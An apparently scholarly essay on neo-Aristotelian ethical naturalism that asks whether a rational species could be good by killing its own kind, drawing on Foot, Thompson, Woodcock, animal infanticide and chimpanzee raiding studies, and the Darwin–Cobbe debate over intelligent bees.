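Foot thought a promise can still bind when breaking it would do no harm. She borrowed a story about an explorer, Mikluho-Maklay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. When the servant fell asleep, the explorer could easily have photographed him without being found out, but he put the camera away. Human beings need to be able to trust one another when nobody is watching, so a promise that lapsed at those times would be of little use to them.

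Rosalind Hursthouse, a philosopher from New Zealand, gives the theory more structure in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). In evaluating a social animal, she says, we ask how well its parts, actions, desires and emotions serve four ends:

- its own survival;
- the continuance of its species;
- its characteristic enjoyments and freedom from pain;
- the good functioning of its social group.

A plant's only ends are survival and reproduction, and an animal that feels but lives alone has no end that concerns a group. Courage, honesty and generosity count as virtues because people who have them generally serve these ends well.

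Other animals, Hursthouse says, have one characteristic way of finding food or raising young, but human beings do these things in countless ways. She then changes the theory a good deal by claiming that we share a *rational* way of going on, meaning any way that we can rightly see as good and as something we have reason to do. A human father who learns that men usually leave child care to women can ask whether that is a good arrangement and change it, whereas a female cheetah cannot ask whether she should rear her cubs alone.

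If the four ends of our species determine what we "rightly" see as good, then a species with other ends would rightly see other things as good. If reason can determine this independently of the species, the four ends play a much smaller role.

### Killing a neighbour for his axe

Foot told Voorhoeve that society depends on certain strict requirements, "like not killing someone and taking their tools". Suppose a woodcutter kills his sleeping neighbour, who never harmed or threatened him, to get the man's axe. The theory condemns him as follows:

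1. Human beings live by working together. They spend years learning from others, make tools that take time to make, and sleep within reach of their neighbours.
2. They cannot live like this unless they can count on their neighbours not to kill them for what they own.
3. Affection and fear of punishment are not enough to secure this, because people have neighbours they do not love and opportunities that nobody sees. So human beings need to treat a neighbour's life as a reason not to kill him, even when killing him would pay.
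4. A human will that responds to this reason is sound in that respect, and one that does not respond is defective, like an owl that cannot see at night.
5. The woodcutter's will did not respond to it, so he acted badly, whatever he wanted and whether or not anyone finds out.

None of these steps uses the word "murder" or assumes that the killing was unjust, so the argument's conclusion is not true merely by definition. The argument also explains how a killing can be bad even if the village does well afterwards. A village can survive one killer, as a wolf pack can survive one idler, but the standard concerns how human beings live, not how much damage one person does.

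The argument's weak point is its initial description of human life. People have also raided and plundered their neighbours throughout recorded history. A cynic could describe the life form by saying that human beings cooperate when they must and kill for gain when they can. Counting cases will not refute the cynic, because descriptions of a life form are not statistical claims.

Thompson answers that observation is not our only way of knowing our own life form. I can know that I am hungry, or that I am taking a camera upstairs to put it away, without observing myself. He suggests that our basic knowledge of what counts as a reason may be similar, a knowledge of the human form from within. But he admits that we can judge which upbringings are sound for a human being only by using the practical judgements that our own upbringing gave us. In *Three Degrees* he accepts that our confidence in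 justice must, at a certain level, be groundless. The argument about the woodcutter can therefore show someone who already rejects the killing what makes it bad, but it would not convert the cynic.

There is also a difference between being a bad human being and doing something bad *for* oneself. The idle wolf is a bad wolf, yet idleness seems to suit it. The anti-human objection concerns what is good for a creature, so Foot needs to connect being good with what is good for oneself. She tries to do this by asking what it is to benefit someone. She considers Frederick and Rosemary West, an English couple who abused and murdered children, and asks whether someone who had made it possible for them to go on enjoying this would have benefited them. She thinks he surely would not, and concludes that the happiness we call the human good consists in enjoying good things, which an innocent will can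 pursue.

Many people will share her reaction to the Wests, but it is less clear that the reaction shows anything about benefit, since a reader may only be refusing to use such a warm word here. Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, whom Woodcock quotes, make the link more directly. They say that what benefits a living thing seems to be whatever helps it live well as the kind of thing it is. This connects the woodcutter's defect with his own good, but it also means that if some other kind of creature lived well by killing, killing would benefit it.

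Foot changed her mind more than once about whether the woodcutter has a reason to be just, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes. In 1959 she argued that the virtues always serve a person's interests, as sound limbs do. In 1972 she held that moral demands, like the rules of etiquette, give reasons only to people with the relevant desires. On this view, a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

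Philippa Foot changed her mind again after Warren Quinn asked why anyone should value practical rationality if it could recommend vile acts. In *Natural Goodness* she treats justice as part of practical rationality, alongside prudence. She argues that a young smoker who doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years is being silly, and that this verdict doesn't depend only on what he happens to want. She challenges anyone who agrees to find a basis for the verdict that does not also condemn injustice. Her answer is that human beings need both prudence and justice, so the reasons, like the virtues, come from the human life form. Levy (2009) replies that natural goodness may be a kind of goodness but cannot provide a foundation for practical rationality.

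### Immoralism about the Martians

In Plato's dialogues, Callicles and Thrasymachus argue that justice is mere convention and that taking it seriously is a vice. Foot, Anscombe and Hursthouse all deny this about human beings, but Thompson says they should grant that it might be exactly right about Martians, and that perhaps they should "confess to immoralism about the Martians". He compares practical reason with sight. Being unable to tell two colours apart is a defect in one species but not in another, and a jellyfish needs no sight at all. He thinks we know no more about what would count as a reason for a Martian than about what would count as good eyesight in one.

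*Three Degrees* separates the parts of Foot's theory that lead to this result. The most abstract part is only the claim that life forms can include practical reason, and that it can take different shapes in different life forms. In one species, appetite might set every goal and thought might only find the means, as David Hume believed of humans. Members of another might also look after their own futures but recognise no other claims, as in Thomas Hobbes's philosophy. Thompson allows that Callicles might even be right about some species, if that idea is coherent. Foot further claims, about humans specifically, that our practical reason is not like this and that justice, benevolence and prudence belong to it.

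On the *species-relative view*, moral norms for humans come from the human life form and need not bind other rational species. This goes further than Aristotle's remarks about gods who have no use for justice. In a species for which Callicles was right, a just individual would be defective, and a normal one would be very close to an anti-human. Foot can tell a Nazi that he is wrong, because he is a human being, but she could not say the same to a Martian who behaved like a Nazi.

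Thompson's comparison with sight is open to question. Good sight varies with a creature's needs, but good logic does not seem to. A Martian who concluded that ducks are fish because all fish swim and ducks swim would be reasoning badly, however Martians live. Thompson says that any creature with practical reason must be able to take means to ends, because that is part of the idea of acting for reasons. He therefore accepts that some norms hold for every rational species, and he disagrees with Kant's followers about how many there are. Studying jellyfish does not settle that question, and Thompson claims only that our practical knowledge is not general enough to rule out an unjust species.

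### Mutants, aliens and the Great Red Dragon

Woodcock's objection is that the theory cannot say whom its norms bind. He presses it with three kinds of case.

Meerkats warn one another of predators with alarm calls. Calling was untypical in the first meerkats that did it, so the theory seems to make those mutants defective, although the same behaviour is good in their descendants. Every trait that a species now has was once untypical in the same way. On this theory, the first of our ancestors with an unusual capacity for sympathy would also have been defective.

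The case is worse when it runs the other way, as Woodcock's example suggests it could. A human mutant might thrive on killing his neighbours, and his descendants might slowly replace everyone else. The mutant is defective and his descendants eventually become sound members of a new kind, but it is hard to say in which generation killing became good.

Foot seems to have tied her judgements to a species at a particular period, which makes what counts as good depend on the period. Woodcock thinks her supporters would do better to reply that a life form is not a list of what is typical in a population. We bring the idea of a life form to our observations to make sense of them, and we can revise it. An emu with small wings looks defective until we think of emus as flightless birds, and then small wings make sense as a way to save resources.

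The theory offers norms for human beings and so, apparently, none for Martians, elves or wookies, even if they reason as we do. Its defenders could say that the same norms bind anything with practical reason, but Woodcock thinks this would make them Kantians rather than Aristotelians. He thinks it would be better to answer that each rational species has its own norms, and that species that live and cooperate in similar ways will have similar ones. This makes friendly aliens less puzzling. But it only gives a reason to expect overlap and doesn't guarantee it, and Woodcock admits that some alien species might be as vicious as anything in a horror film.

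Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*, believes he is turning into the Great Red Dragon from a painting by William Blake. He says he began as a man and has become something more, and that his victims matter no more than slugs. A Kantian can reply that morality binds Dolarhyde because he reasons, but a follower of Foot has to show that he is human. His genes and anatomy would show this easily, but the reply to the mutant case was that such facts don't settle a creature's life form. And if people have to interpret their own life form, Woodcock asks, what stops Dolarhyde from interpreting himself as a dragon? Similarly, a habitual liar could declare herself a normal member of a species called "shmumans".

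These cases make up his trilemma:

- If biological facts fix who belongs to the species, mutants come out as defective when they should not.
- If rational agency fixes who is bound, the theory turns into Kant's.
- If we ourselves author the life form, and each life form has its own norms, a killer can opt out by claiming to belong to another one.

Woodcock compares arguing with the theory's defenders to a game of whack-a-mole, because each of their answers brings back a problem that another answer had dealt with.

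His opponents have replies. Groll and Lott insist that we can learn about a life form only by observing it, as we do with bobcats, and that to evaluate an animal we need to know what kind of animal it is. They would say that facts about the species constrain interpretation, so Dolarhyde cannot simply invent his own norms. One of Woodcock's notes adds that a community relies on specialists for such knowledge, and Dolarhyde is not a specialist on his own kind. John Hacker-Wright accepts that we bring values to the interpretation of our own form. He has also tried to show, by methods like those of the Kantians, why someone who knows that he is human should care about being a good one. Woodcock answers that Dolarhyde is asking a different question, which is why he must count as human at all.

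Thompson's own account contains a stronger reply than any of these. He argues that the concept *human* works rather like the word "I". A man who believes he is Napoleon still refers to himself when he says "I". Similarly, Thompson holds that "my life form" refers to whatever form makes the speaker's thinking possible, even if the speaker has false beliefs about it. Dolarhyde's thoughts come from a human life, with a human language and upbringing, so his form is human whatever he thinks it is. Thompson also compares a life form to a language, since an English speaker who announces that "yes" now means "no" in his private language is still speaking English.

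This seems to me to answer the Dragon, because interpreting a life form never meant choosing one.

The case of the Dragon shows that a theory of this kind needs facts about which life form a creature has, and Thompson can supply them. But the same reply implies that if there were real dragons whose form of life required killing people to inspire awe, as Woodcock imagines, they would do nothing wrong by their own standard. Woodcock compares them with lions that kill hyenas to gain an advantage. He also mentions the option of saying that the norms bind only those who identify with the human species, but he expects Foot's supporters to reject it, because it would take them back to something like the position she abandoned after 1972.

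### Moral Twin Earth

Some philosophers see this relativity as a strength. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, uses it to answer a thought experiment that Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised against the view that moral facts are natural facts. Their experiment borrows from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which its people call "water", is not H₂O. Putnam concluded that their word refers to a different substance than ours does. A visitor from Earth who discovered the difference would stop arguing with its people about what water is made of.

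Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use the same moral words as we do but feel guilt more strongly and sympathy less. They suppose that the consequences of actions guide our use of these words, while duties guide our twins' use. If a word refers to whatever guides its use, "good" refers to different things on the two planets, and a human and a twin who argued about right and wrong would be talking past each other. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly false, because the two would really disagree.

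Freiman replies with Geach's point that the meaning of "good" depends on the noun it modifies. On both planets, "good human being" means one who functions well as a human being. If humans and their twins have the same characteristic way of functioning, the phrase also applies to the same people, and at least one side is mistaken. He compares the dispute to one between zoologists who claim that good lions have sharp claws and zoologists who claim that they have dull ones. Knowing more about lions would settle that dispute.

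Freiman then imagines that the twins' nature differs much more from ours. Evolution has made them like worker ants that can reason, indifferent to their own pleasure and lives and no fonder of their own children than of anyone else's. He happily accepts that impersonal benevolence would then be part of what makes a twin good, although it is not part of what makes us good. He says this relativism is no more worrying than the fact that a good lion differs from a good elephant. It also leaves the theory intact, since the theory requires only that the moral facts be the same wherever the relevant natural facts are the same.

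That is a fair answer to Horgan and Timmons, but Freiman chose a species whose strange virtue is an excess of kindness. The same reasoning applies to twins who evolved to thrive on killing their neighbours, and few people would accept that result as happily. His answer also leaves out part of what made the thought experiment persuasive. Suppose an anti-human and a human argue over whether the anti-human should kill the old man next door. On Freiman's account, if both know the facts, the anti-human is right that killing him would make it a good anti-human, and the human can agree, so they have nothing left to argue about. Most people would feel that the important question was still open. Freiman could say that this feeling comes from hearing "good" without its noun, and Geach would agree, but it is much harder to dismiss here than in the case of lions and elephants.

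### As natural as an oak

Recent defences of the theory mostly answer a different charge, that it is out of date or unscientific. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, argues that it earns the name "naturalism" by treating human beings as continuous with other living things. Facts about oaks are natural facts, and so are facts about what is good in an oak, because they rest on the nature of oaks. If moral goodness is the same kind of goodness in another living thing, it too is natural, even if biologists could not discover it by their own methods. Moosavi stresses that for Hursthouse the relevant idea of a human being is that of a living species with a place in the biological order, not that of a person, a rational agent or an immortal soul.

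This defends naturalism well, but it is a poor defence of the claim that anti-humans are impossible. Roots, tails and eyesight differ between species, and the more closely the virtues resemble them, the more reason we have to expect the virtues to differ too. Eckert (2025) argues that Foot aimed in *Natural Goodness* to give Aristotelian ethics the consistent philosophy of nature it needs. If so, her followers cannot easily drop the comparison with plants and animals when it becomes inconvenient.

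Tom Angier, editor of a *Cambridge Companion* on natural law ethics, defends an older, related theory in *The Norms of Nature*, a post for Cambridge University Press. Angier argues that if firefighters ought to put out fires, then human beings plausibly also have norms that come from being human. Angier replies to Hume's objection that no "ought" follows from an "is" by arguing that the relevant claims about nature were evaluative from the start. In response to Darwin's challenge to the idea that nature has purposes, Angier cites Edward Feser's work on essences.

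Neither reply applies to a second rational species. Angier describes natural law as a set of objective norms based on different species-natures, which allows for a nature very unlike ours. Angier ranks human goods above those of other animals because no chimpanzee or dolphin has written a symphony or designed a rocket, but an anti-human might do both.

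## Killing, infanticide and forced mating in other animals

Foot used the wolf pack, in which a sound wolf joins the hunt, to illustrate how animals should treat one another. But in many species, animals also kill their own kind, and some of the killers leave more offspring as a result. If the characteristic life of a species sets the standard for its members, the standard for some species may include killing their own kind.

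### Chimpanzees and their neighbours

Male chimpanzees sometimes band together to attack and kill members of a neighbouring community. Biologists have proposed either that this killing evolved because it wins the killers land, food or mates, or that people cause it by clearing forests and feeding the apes.

Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, tested both explanations on five decades of records from 18 communities of chimpanzees and four of bonobos, our other closest living relative. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which field workers saw 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. The killings came from 15 of the 18 communities. Males made up 92 per cent of the attackers, and in raids on other communities the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. The bonobo records contained one suspected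 killing.

The team then compared 16 statistical models of why some communities kill more than others. The best one used only the number of adult males and population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the model based on human interference. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, a fairly undisturbed forest where nobody had ever fed the apes. Bossou, the site that people had changed most, had no killings. The weight of each factor is less certain, since only the number of males still had a clear effect once the team added the suspected killings or the bonobos. The study is good evidence that chimpanzees kill when doing so carries little risk to them, but it did not measure whether the killers benefited.

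Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared births and infant survival before and after the Ngogo chimpanzees expanded their territory. Between 1998 and 2008 these chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups. In 2009 they moved into land where many of the victims had lived, which made their territory 22 per cent larger. Females gave birth to 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. An infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 per cent to 8 per cent. The males who did nearly all the killing shared in the gain, because males of the group had fathered all the infants.

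The study compares one community before and after a single event, so it cannot rule out every other cause. The researchers checked the most obvious one, a better food supply, and found that fruit was no more plentiful after the expansion than before. The study remains the most direct evidence that killing neighbours can leave chimpanzees with more surviving young.

By 2018 the Ngogo community had split into two groups with separate territories. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the next seven years one group made 24 attacks on the other and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The attackers came from the smaller group, which had 83 members against 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, cautions against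 calling the conflict a civil war. It is too soon to know whether the killings will help the attackers raise more young.

The split matters because the anti-human argument has to define murder as killing a member of one's own community. Of the 99 killings that Wilson and colleagues classed as observed or inferred, 62 had victims from another community, and such raids look more like war than murder. The adult victims of the later Ngogo attacks had lived alongside their killers for years. It is debatable whether they still belonged to the same community when they died, but the infants killed in those attacks had certainly threatened nobody.

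### Infants, nestmates and eggs

Infanticide is much more widespread than raiding. In *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, Lukas and Huchard gathered records on 260 mammal species and found that males kill infants in 119 of them. They counted a species as free of infanticide only if researchers had watched its mothers and young for more than three breeding seasons.

The usual explanation is that a nursing mother in many species cannot conceive, so a male who kills her infant can father the next one sooner. If so, infanticide should be less common where females breed once a year anyway, and Lukas and Huchard found it in 28 per cent of such species, compared with 76 per cent of the others. It was also more common where a few males father most of the young and soon lose their position. In species with infanticide, the top male typically fathered 67 per cent of the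 young, compared with 35 per cent in species without it, and kept his rank for about half as long.

Male lions that take over a pride often kill the young cubs of the males they have driven out. In *Sexually Selected Infanticide in a Polygynous Bat*, Knörnschild, Ueberschaer and colleagues (2011) report watching a male bat repeatedly injure the pups of two females in his harem until one pup died, after which he mated with its mother. Infanticide accounts for 27 per cent of infant deaths among lions and 60 per cent among geladas, a kind of monkey, according to figures collected in *Infant Mortality Risk and Paternity Certainty Are Associated with Postnatal Maternal Behavior*.

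Females kill infants too. Lukas and Huchard found this in 89 of 289 mammal species, according to *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog*, and they think females mostly do it to prevent competition with their own young.

The evidence that violence benefits the attacker is weaker for elephant seals. Bulls fight for control of a harem, and the winner fathers most of the pups, so fighting clearly benefits the winner. But bulls also crush pups on crowded beaches and force themselves on females that are leaving for the sea. Crushing a pup has no obvious benefit for the bull, because females breed once a year whether or not their pups survive. A forced mating may produce a pup, but it may also injure or kill the female. The review *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion* makes a similar distinction, treating killing infants as often adaptive and killing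 females as probably maladaptive.

In several species of eagles and boobies, the older chick kills its younger sibling by pecking it or driving it from the nest, and the parents usually do nothing. The survivor gets all the food. The parents seem to lay the second egg in case they lose the first.

Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. Workers cannot mate, but their unfertilised eggs can develop into males. A queen mates with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. A worker shares on average a quarter of her genes with the queen's sons, her brothers, but only an eighth with a half-sister's sons. By eating a half-sister's egg, she makes room for a closer relative. This gives her no offspring of her own, but it helps her genes spread through her mother's sons.

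### Good for the male lion

These cases can be turned into an objection to the claim that nature rules out murder:

1. What is good in an animal is whatever plays a part in the characteristic life of its kind, chiefly by helping it to survive and reproduce.
2. When male lions take over a pride, they kill the cubs, and this helps them to reproduce.
3. So killing the cubs is good in a male lion, and a male that spared them would be to that extent defective.
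4. So a creature's nature can make it good for that creature to kill members of its own kind that have done it no harm.

The second premise has the same form as "the wolf hunts in packs". A defender of Foot might call the killing a malfunction, ordinary aggression gone too far. But *Origins of violence*, a comparative study of primates, found that the species whose members squabble most are not the ones most likely to kill, which is a reason to doubt this explanation.

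Hursthouse's four ends give the defender a somewhat stronger reply. Infanticide helps the male lion reproduce, but it hardly helps the pride function well, and it kills young that the species needs. On her account, the infanticidal lion might be a bad lion after all.

The chimpanzee raids at Ngogo are harder to condemn on these grounds. The attackers ran little risk, their community gained land, and more of its infants survived. Hursthouse could object that the raids did not help the species continue, because the neighbours' losses offset Ngogo's gains. But the same is true when a wolf pack takes another pack's hunting ground, and few would call those wolves defective.

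Human beings may have similar dispositions. Several critics accuse Foot and her followers of assuming, too cheerfully, that a scientific study of human nature would find justice and kindness. Moosavi's *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* calls this the "Pollyanna Problem", after the heroine of a children's novel who sees good in everything. The critics cite research suggesting that people value dominance too much to be just, that mothers have sometimes gained by killing infants of one sex, and that hostility to outsiders helps groups to cooperate. One critic, Elijah Millgram, cites the claim that natural selection has adapted men to commit rape in some circumstances.

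Other scholars have disputed some of this research, particularly the claim about rape. Moosavi does not think the defence should depend on those scholars being right. Even if better studies confirmed the claim, nobody would conclude that rape was a virtue, so a theory that leaves that question to biologists is mistaken whatever they find.

### What a behaviour is for and what makes a life go well

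Micah Lott answers one version of the objection in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* (2012). He is responding to William FitzPatrick, who argued in a 2000 book that the functions found in nature have no essential connection to an animal's good.

FitzPatrick restates the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. He thinks the difference has to be explained by history, since hearts spread because they pumped blood and not because they made a noise. Natural selection favours a trait when it spreads copies of the genes behind it, whether or not it benefits the animal. So the parts and habits of living things are ultimately organised towards passing on genes, and any benefit to the animal is a means to that or a side effect. His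 example is fighting among elephant seals, which has an evolved function and often leaves the fighters injured or dead.

FitzPatrick distinguishes an animal's good from its evolved functions, and argues that this leaves Foot's talk of flourishing without support in biology. If the distinction holds, it also undermines the objection from the lions, because the fact that infanticide evolved would not show that it is good for the killer. Lott accepts the distinction but denies that Foot ever meant the evolutionary kind of function. A judgement about a life form describes how creatures of that kind live, and an account of how they came to live that way cannot replace it.

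That answer works best where the two kinds of function differ. FitzPatrick describes a conflict in ant colonies between the queen and the sterile workers over how many males and females to raise. The workers' behaviour has an evolved function even though it doesn't give them or the colony more offspring, and it would be odd to say that an ant lives better because of it.

It works much less well for the lions, as Lott's treatment of the seals shows. According to Moosavi's *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, Lott replies to FitzPatrick that painful fights can still contribute to a seal's flourishing, because reproducing is part of how a seal flourishes. Foot therefore doesn't have to call the fights bad for seals. But infanticide also helps a male lion reproduce, so by the same reasoning it must contribute to his flourishing. The Aristotelian counted reproduction among a dog's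 goods from the start, and cannot easily drop it when the method is unpleasant.

Moosavi tries to ground Lott's distinction in science. She thinks it is not enough to say, as he and others do, that we need the idea of a life form to recognise things as alive. Newton showed that people's intuition that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it is wrong, and ordinary ways of thinking about animals might be wrong too.

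So she turns to the *organizational* account of function, which looks at what a part does now rather than why it evolved. On this account, a heart has its function because it helps to maintain the body that maintains it. Moosavi argues that biologists need functions of this sort as well as the historical sort, and that we can't identify them without some idea of what it is for the organism to do well. If she is right, the concept of flourishing belongs in modern biology as well as in Aristotle's.

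An organizational account of function can't exclude infanticide by counting only what maintains the animal's own body. Killing cubs does nothing to maintain the lion's body, and the fight to take over the pride may wreck it, but mating and feeding the young don't maintain the parent's body either. Foot could not use a theory on which a lioness gains nothing, as a lioness, from raising cubs. Moosavi describes the life of plants and animals as roughly self-maintenance and reproduction. If contributing to reproduction is enough to give a behavior a function, infanticide has one too, because it helps the male reproduce.

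She doesn't claim otherwise. She aims to show that flourishing is a respectable idea, and she leaves the details of *human* flourishing outside biology. This does block the inference from chimpanzees to us, since on her view no study of apes or of human evolution could establish that raiding is part of a good human life.

Lott argues that human beings pursue their natural ends by practical reason, so we have to know what counts as a good reason before we can say what is good in a human life. People with practical wisdom have this knowledge, and it can't be obtained in a laboratory. Moosavi points out that this is a problem for a theory that is meant to be naturalistic, because standards of good reasoning are no more obviously natural than standards of right and wrong. If natural goodness means what evolution favours, it is part of nature but no guide to virtue, and if it means what a wise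 person approves of, it fits our ideas of virtue but may no longer be part of nature.

Jay Odenbaugh thinks Foot's followers cannot escape this choice. In *Nothing in ethics makes sense except in the light of evolution?* he defends them against critics who say evolution leaves no room for a human essence, because he thinks those critics demand too much of an essence. His objection is about function. He accepts the historical account as the only good scientific theory of what things in nature are supposed to do, and he finds that it leads to intolerable judgments about human conduct.

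Including cultural as well as genetic evolution does not solve the problem. People often punish cheats even when this leaves them worse off, and the habit may have spread because groups with it outlasted others. Its function would then be to drive less cooperative groups to extinction. Odenbaugh concludes that Foot's followers must either revise morality drastically or accept a kind of vitalism, the idea that living things obey principles that science does not describe.

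Moosavi's work weakens Odenbaugh's case, because the historical account may not be the only good one. But neither of Odenbaugh's alternatives would help show that anti-humans are impossible. If we revised morality to fit our evolutionary history, some killing for gain might turn out to be good even for human beings. If human flourishing depends on principles outside biology, then biology does not rule out a murderous nature, so something else must if anti-humans are impossible.

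Moosavi has also proposed a change to Foot's theory that could leave it more open to the objection. *Natural Goodness without Natural History* considers individuals rather like the first meerkats to give alarm calls, whose useful new behavior counts as a defect when judged by the usual life of their species. Moosavi would instead judge such an animal by what it would do in different conditions. This is fairer to an animal that has found a new way to live, but if one individual's makeup can set the standard, the objection might need only a single anti-human rather than a whole species.

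### Killing without choosing

A simpler answer is that lions and chimpanzees do not murder anyone. Aristotle says in book III of the *Ethics* that children and the lower animals can act voluntarily but cannot make choices, which he thinks involves deliberation. A lion doesn't deliberate about whether to kill cubs, so killing them doesn't make it unjust.

Albert, Schiel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Infanticide in Non‐Human Primates*, reviewed 54 years of research and declined to judge what the animals intended, because behaviour is a poor guide to motive. They also found that human expectations had influenced researchers' choice of words. Reports using the word "infanticide" named 135 males and 53 females as killers, but when females killed, researchers often wrote of "abuse" or "neglect". The difference between the sexes disappeared when the reviewers counted all the deaths together.

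Chimpanzees may have some aims when they kill. Wilson and colleagues mention attackers who took infants from their mothers and killed them, but left the mothers alive even though they seemed able to kill both. That looks selective, but it falls well short of asking whether one has good reason to kill an infant. On Aristotle's view, only a creature that can ask this sort of question can be just or unjust.

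Animals are not to blame for killing, but the objection was about what is good for a creature. Foot calls an oak's roots good and an idle wolf defective, although neither the oak nor the wolf chose anything. If creatures without choice can have natural goods and defects, infanticide can be a natural good for a lion, even though he is blameless.

The reply does remove any direct counterexample, because the three practices involve doing something deliberately, for gain or enjoyment, and perhaps no lion or seal does anything in that sense. The animals show that a nature can be organised around killing its own kind, but they are not examples of a creature that kills and also reasons about it.

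### Only rational animals

The claim that anti-humans are impossible is about rational animals, and on any ordinary view lions and honeybees are not rational. Logically, then, nothing a non-rational creature does could make the claim false, just as a green frog is no evidence against the claim that all ravens are black.

This reply succeeds, but it gives up some of the argument's support. The examples of dogs and oaks made it attractive to tie a creature's good to its natural ends, but the examples of lions and chimpanzees suggest that killing the young of one's own kind, or one's neighbours, can serve those ends. Reason would therefore have to take priority even over an animal nature that includes such killing.

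Human beings are a poor test of whether reason can overcome a nature organised around killing. We have moral objections to killing, but we may never have had such a nature. We are as closely related to bonobos as to chimpanzees, and bonobos often spend long periods peacefully with members of other groups, although *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes a recent exception. Wood and colleagues leave it open whether gains like those at Ngogo played any part in human evolution.

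Scientists who study chimpanzees often add a hopeful remark. *Natural born killers* (2014), a University of Michigan release about the comparison of 18 chimpanzee communities, ends with the point that killing is not inevitable even among chimpanzees, and that humans can change their behaviour in ways chimpanzees can't. In Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, the researcher Brooks makes a similar point about bonobos and says that our evolutionary past does not determine our future.

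Both remarks are about what creatures like us are able to do. A chimpanzee that could reason would be able to do the same, and might learn from bonobos that apes can live next to strangers without killing them. But it could be able to stop raiding without having a reason to stop, and at Ngogo the raids left the killers' community with more land and more living infants.

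## Whether reason would change a bee's or a wolf's ends

A lion cannot ask whether it should kill a rival's cubs. If it could, it might stop, or it might decide that it had good reason to continue. No experiment can settle which, so people who argue about it use imaginary animals. The best known are Charles Darwin's bees.

### A sacred duty to kill one's brothers

Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows, sympathise with them to some degree and help them. He thought these instincts were always present, whereas a desire such as hunger is strong for a while and then hard to recall. An animal with a good memory would therefore feel dissatisfied after giving in to a passing desire against its social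 instincts. Language would then let the community express its wishes, and habit would strengthen obedience to them.

Darwin did not think every such conscience would resemble ours. Animals differ in what they find beautiful, and he supposed they might similarly differ about right and wrong. If human beings grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees kill the drones. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

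The people Darwin imagines come close to being anti-humans, since they reason and kill members of their own community who have done no harm. But they kill for the good of the hive, not for private gain. Darwin says only that they would *think* the killing a duty, which leaves open whether they would be right.

Darwin's account of conscience doesn't clearly support even that conclusion. He explains remorse as what an animal feels after it has acted on a passing impulse against a lasting one. Worker bees live beside the drones all summer, then turn on them. If an intelligent worker had any lasting affection for her brothers, killing them might be the passing impulse she later regretted. Darwin's result follows only if her loyalty to the hive is stronger and more lasting than her attachment to any bee in it.

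### Cobbe's compass

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer and campaigner who was then a friend of Darwin's, attacked the bee example in her essay *Darwinism in Morals*. She called the idea behind it "the saddest doctrine of all", though she did not object to evolution itself and could not understand why free-minded religious people disliked it.

She accepted that which acts are right can depend on circumstances. We can prove by geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a particular field to find out whether it is such a triangle. Similarly, she thought, we know by intuition that we ought to love our neighbour, but we learn from experience what our neighbour needs. In a world where nobody needed food there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. If Darwin had meant only this, she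 would have agreed with him.

She thought Darwin meant that moral principles themselves could have been reversed, because the idea of benevolence can't be stretched to cover the workers' killing of the drones. Until then, she wrote, people had believed that conscience swings but still points to one pole. On Darwin's view, it could swing right round the circle and be equally trustworthy wherever it stopped. She added that God, if he existed, might then also have a code of right that included every cruelty.

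Her argument so far mostly describes what we would lose if Darwin were right. As evidence that he was wrong, she said that some peoples had killed infants and the old for thousands of years because it was useful, yet nobody had ever reported that these peoples had come to think it a duty.

Cobbe's 1874 essay on sympathy undermines this claim. In a footnote she repeats a story about a young man in Fiji who invited a visitor to his mother's funeral. The mother walked in the procession, apparently as cheerful as anyone. When the visitor protested, the son replied that "her sons ought to put her to death", now that she had lived long enough. The story reached Cobbe at third hand, in a literature full of contempt for the people it described. But if it is even roughly accurate, it records the step that she said nobody had seen.

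Cobbe had a better objection in her account of remorse. If you accidentally cause a friend's death while trying hard to save him during an accident at sea, you will feel regret, perhaps for life. If you hold back the means of saving him out of jealousy, you will feel remorse, even if nobody can ever find out. She argued that Darwin's theory explains the pity that returns when anger has passed, but not the sense of having done wrong. The same objection applies to a worker bee who had spared her brothers. She might feel the discomfort of an unsatisfied instinct, and Darwin says that an "inward monitor" would tell her she ought to have killed them, but it is hard to see how this "ought" differs from the regret of someone who has skipped a meal.

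### A superior bee

Darwin replied almost at once through his wife, Emma, who wrote to Cobbe on 14 April 1871 that he thought the principle of acting for the good of the community and the species would still hold "sovereign sway" among intelligent bees. He made the same point that day in a letter to John Morley, a journalist who had reviewed the book. Morley, contrary to Cobbe, had treated the bees as a clear example of how the conditions of social life give rise to morality.

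These letters also show that Cobbe's article was out by 14 April 1871, when Darwin was already answering it. The Spectator praised it the next day. Darwin's later note on the dispute misdates the article to April 1872, and several writers cite it under that year, probably because Cobbe reprinted it in a book in 1872.

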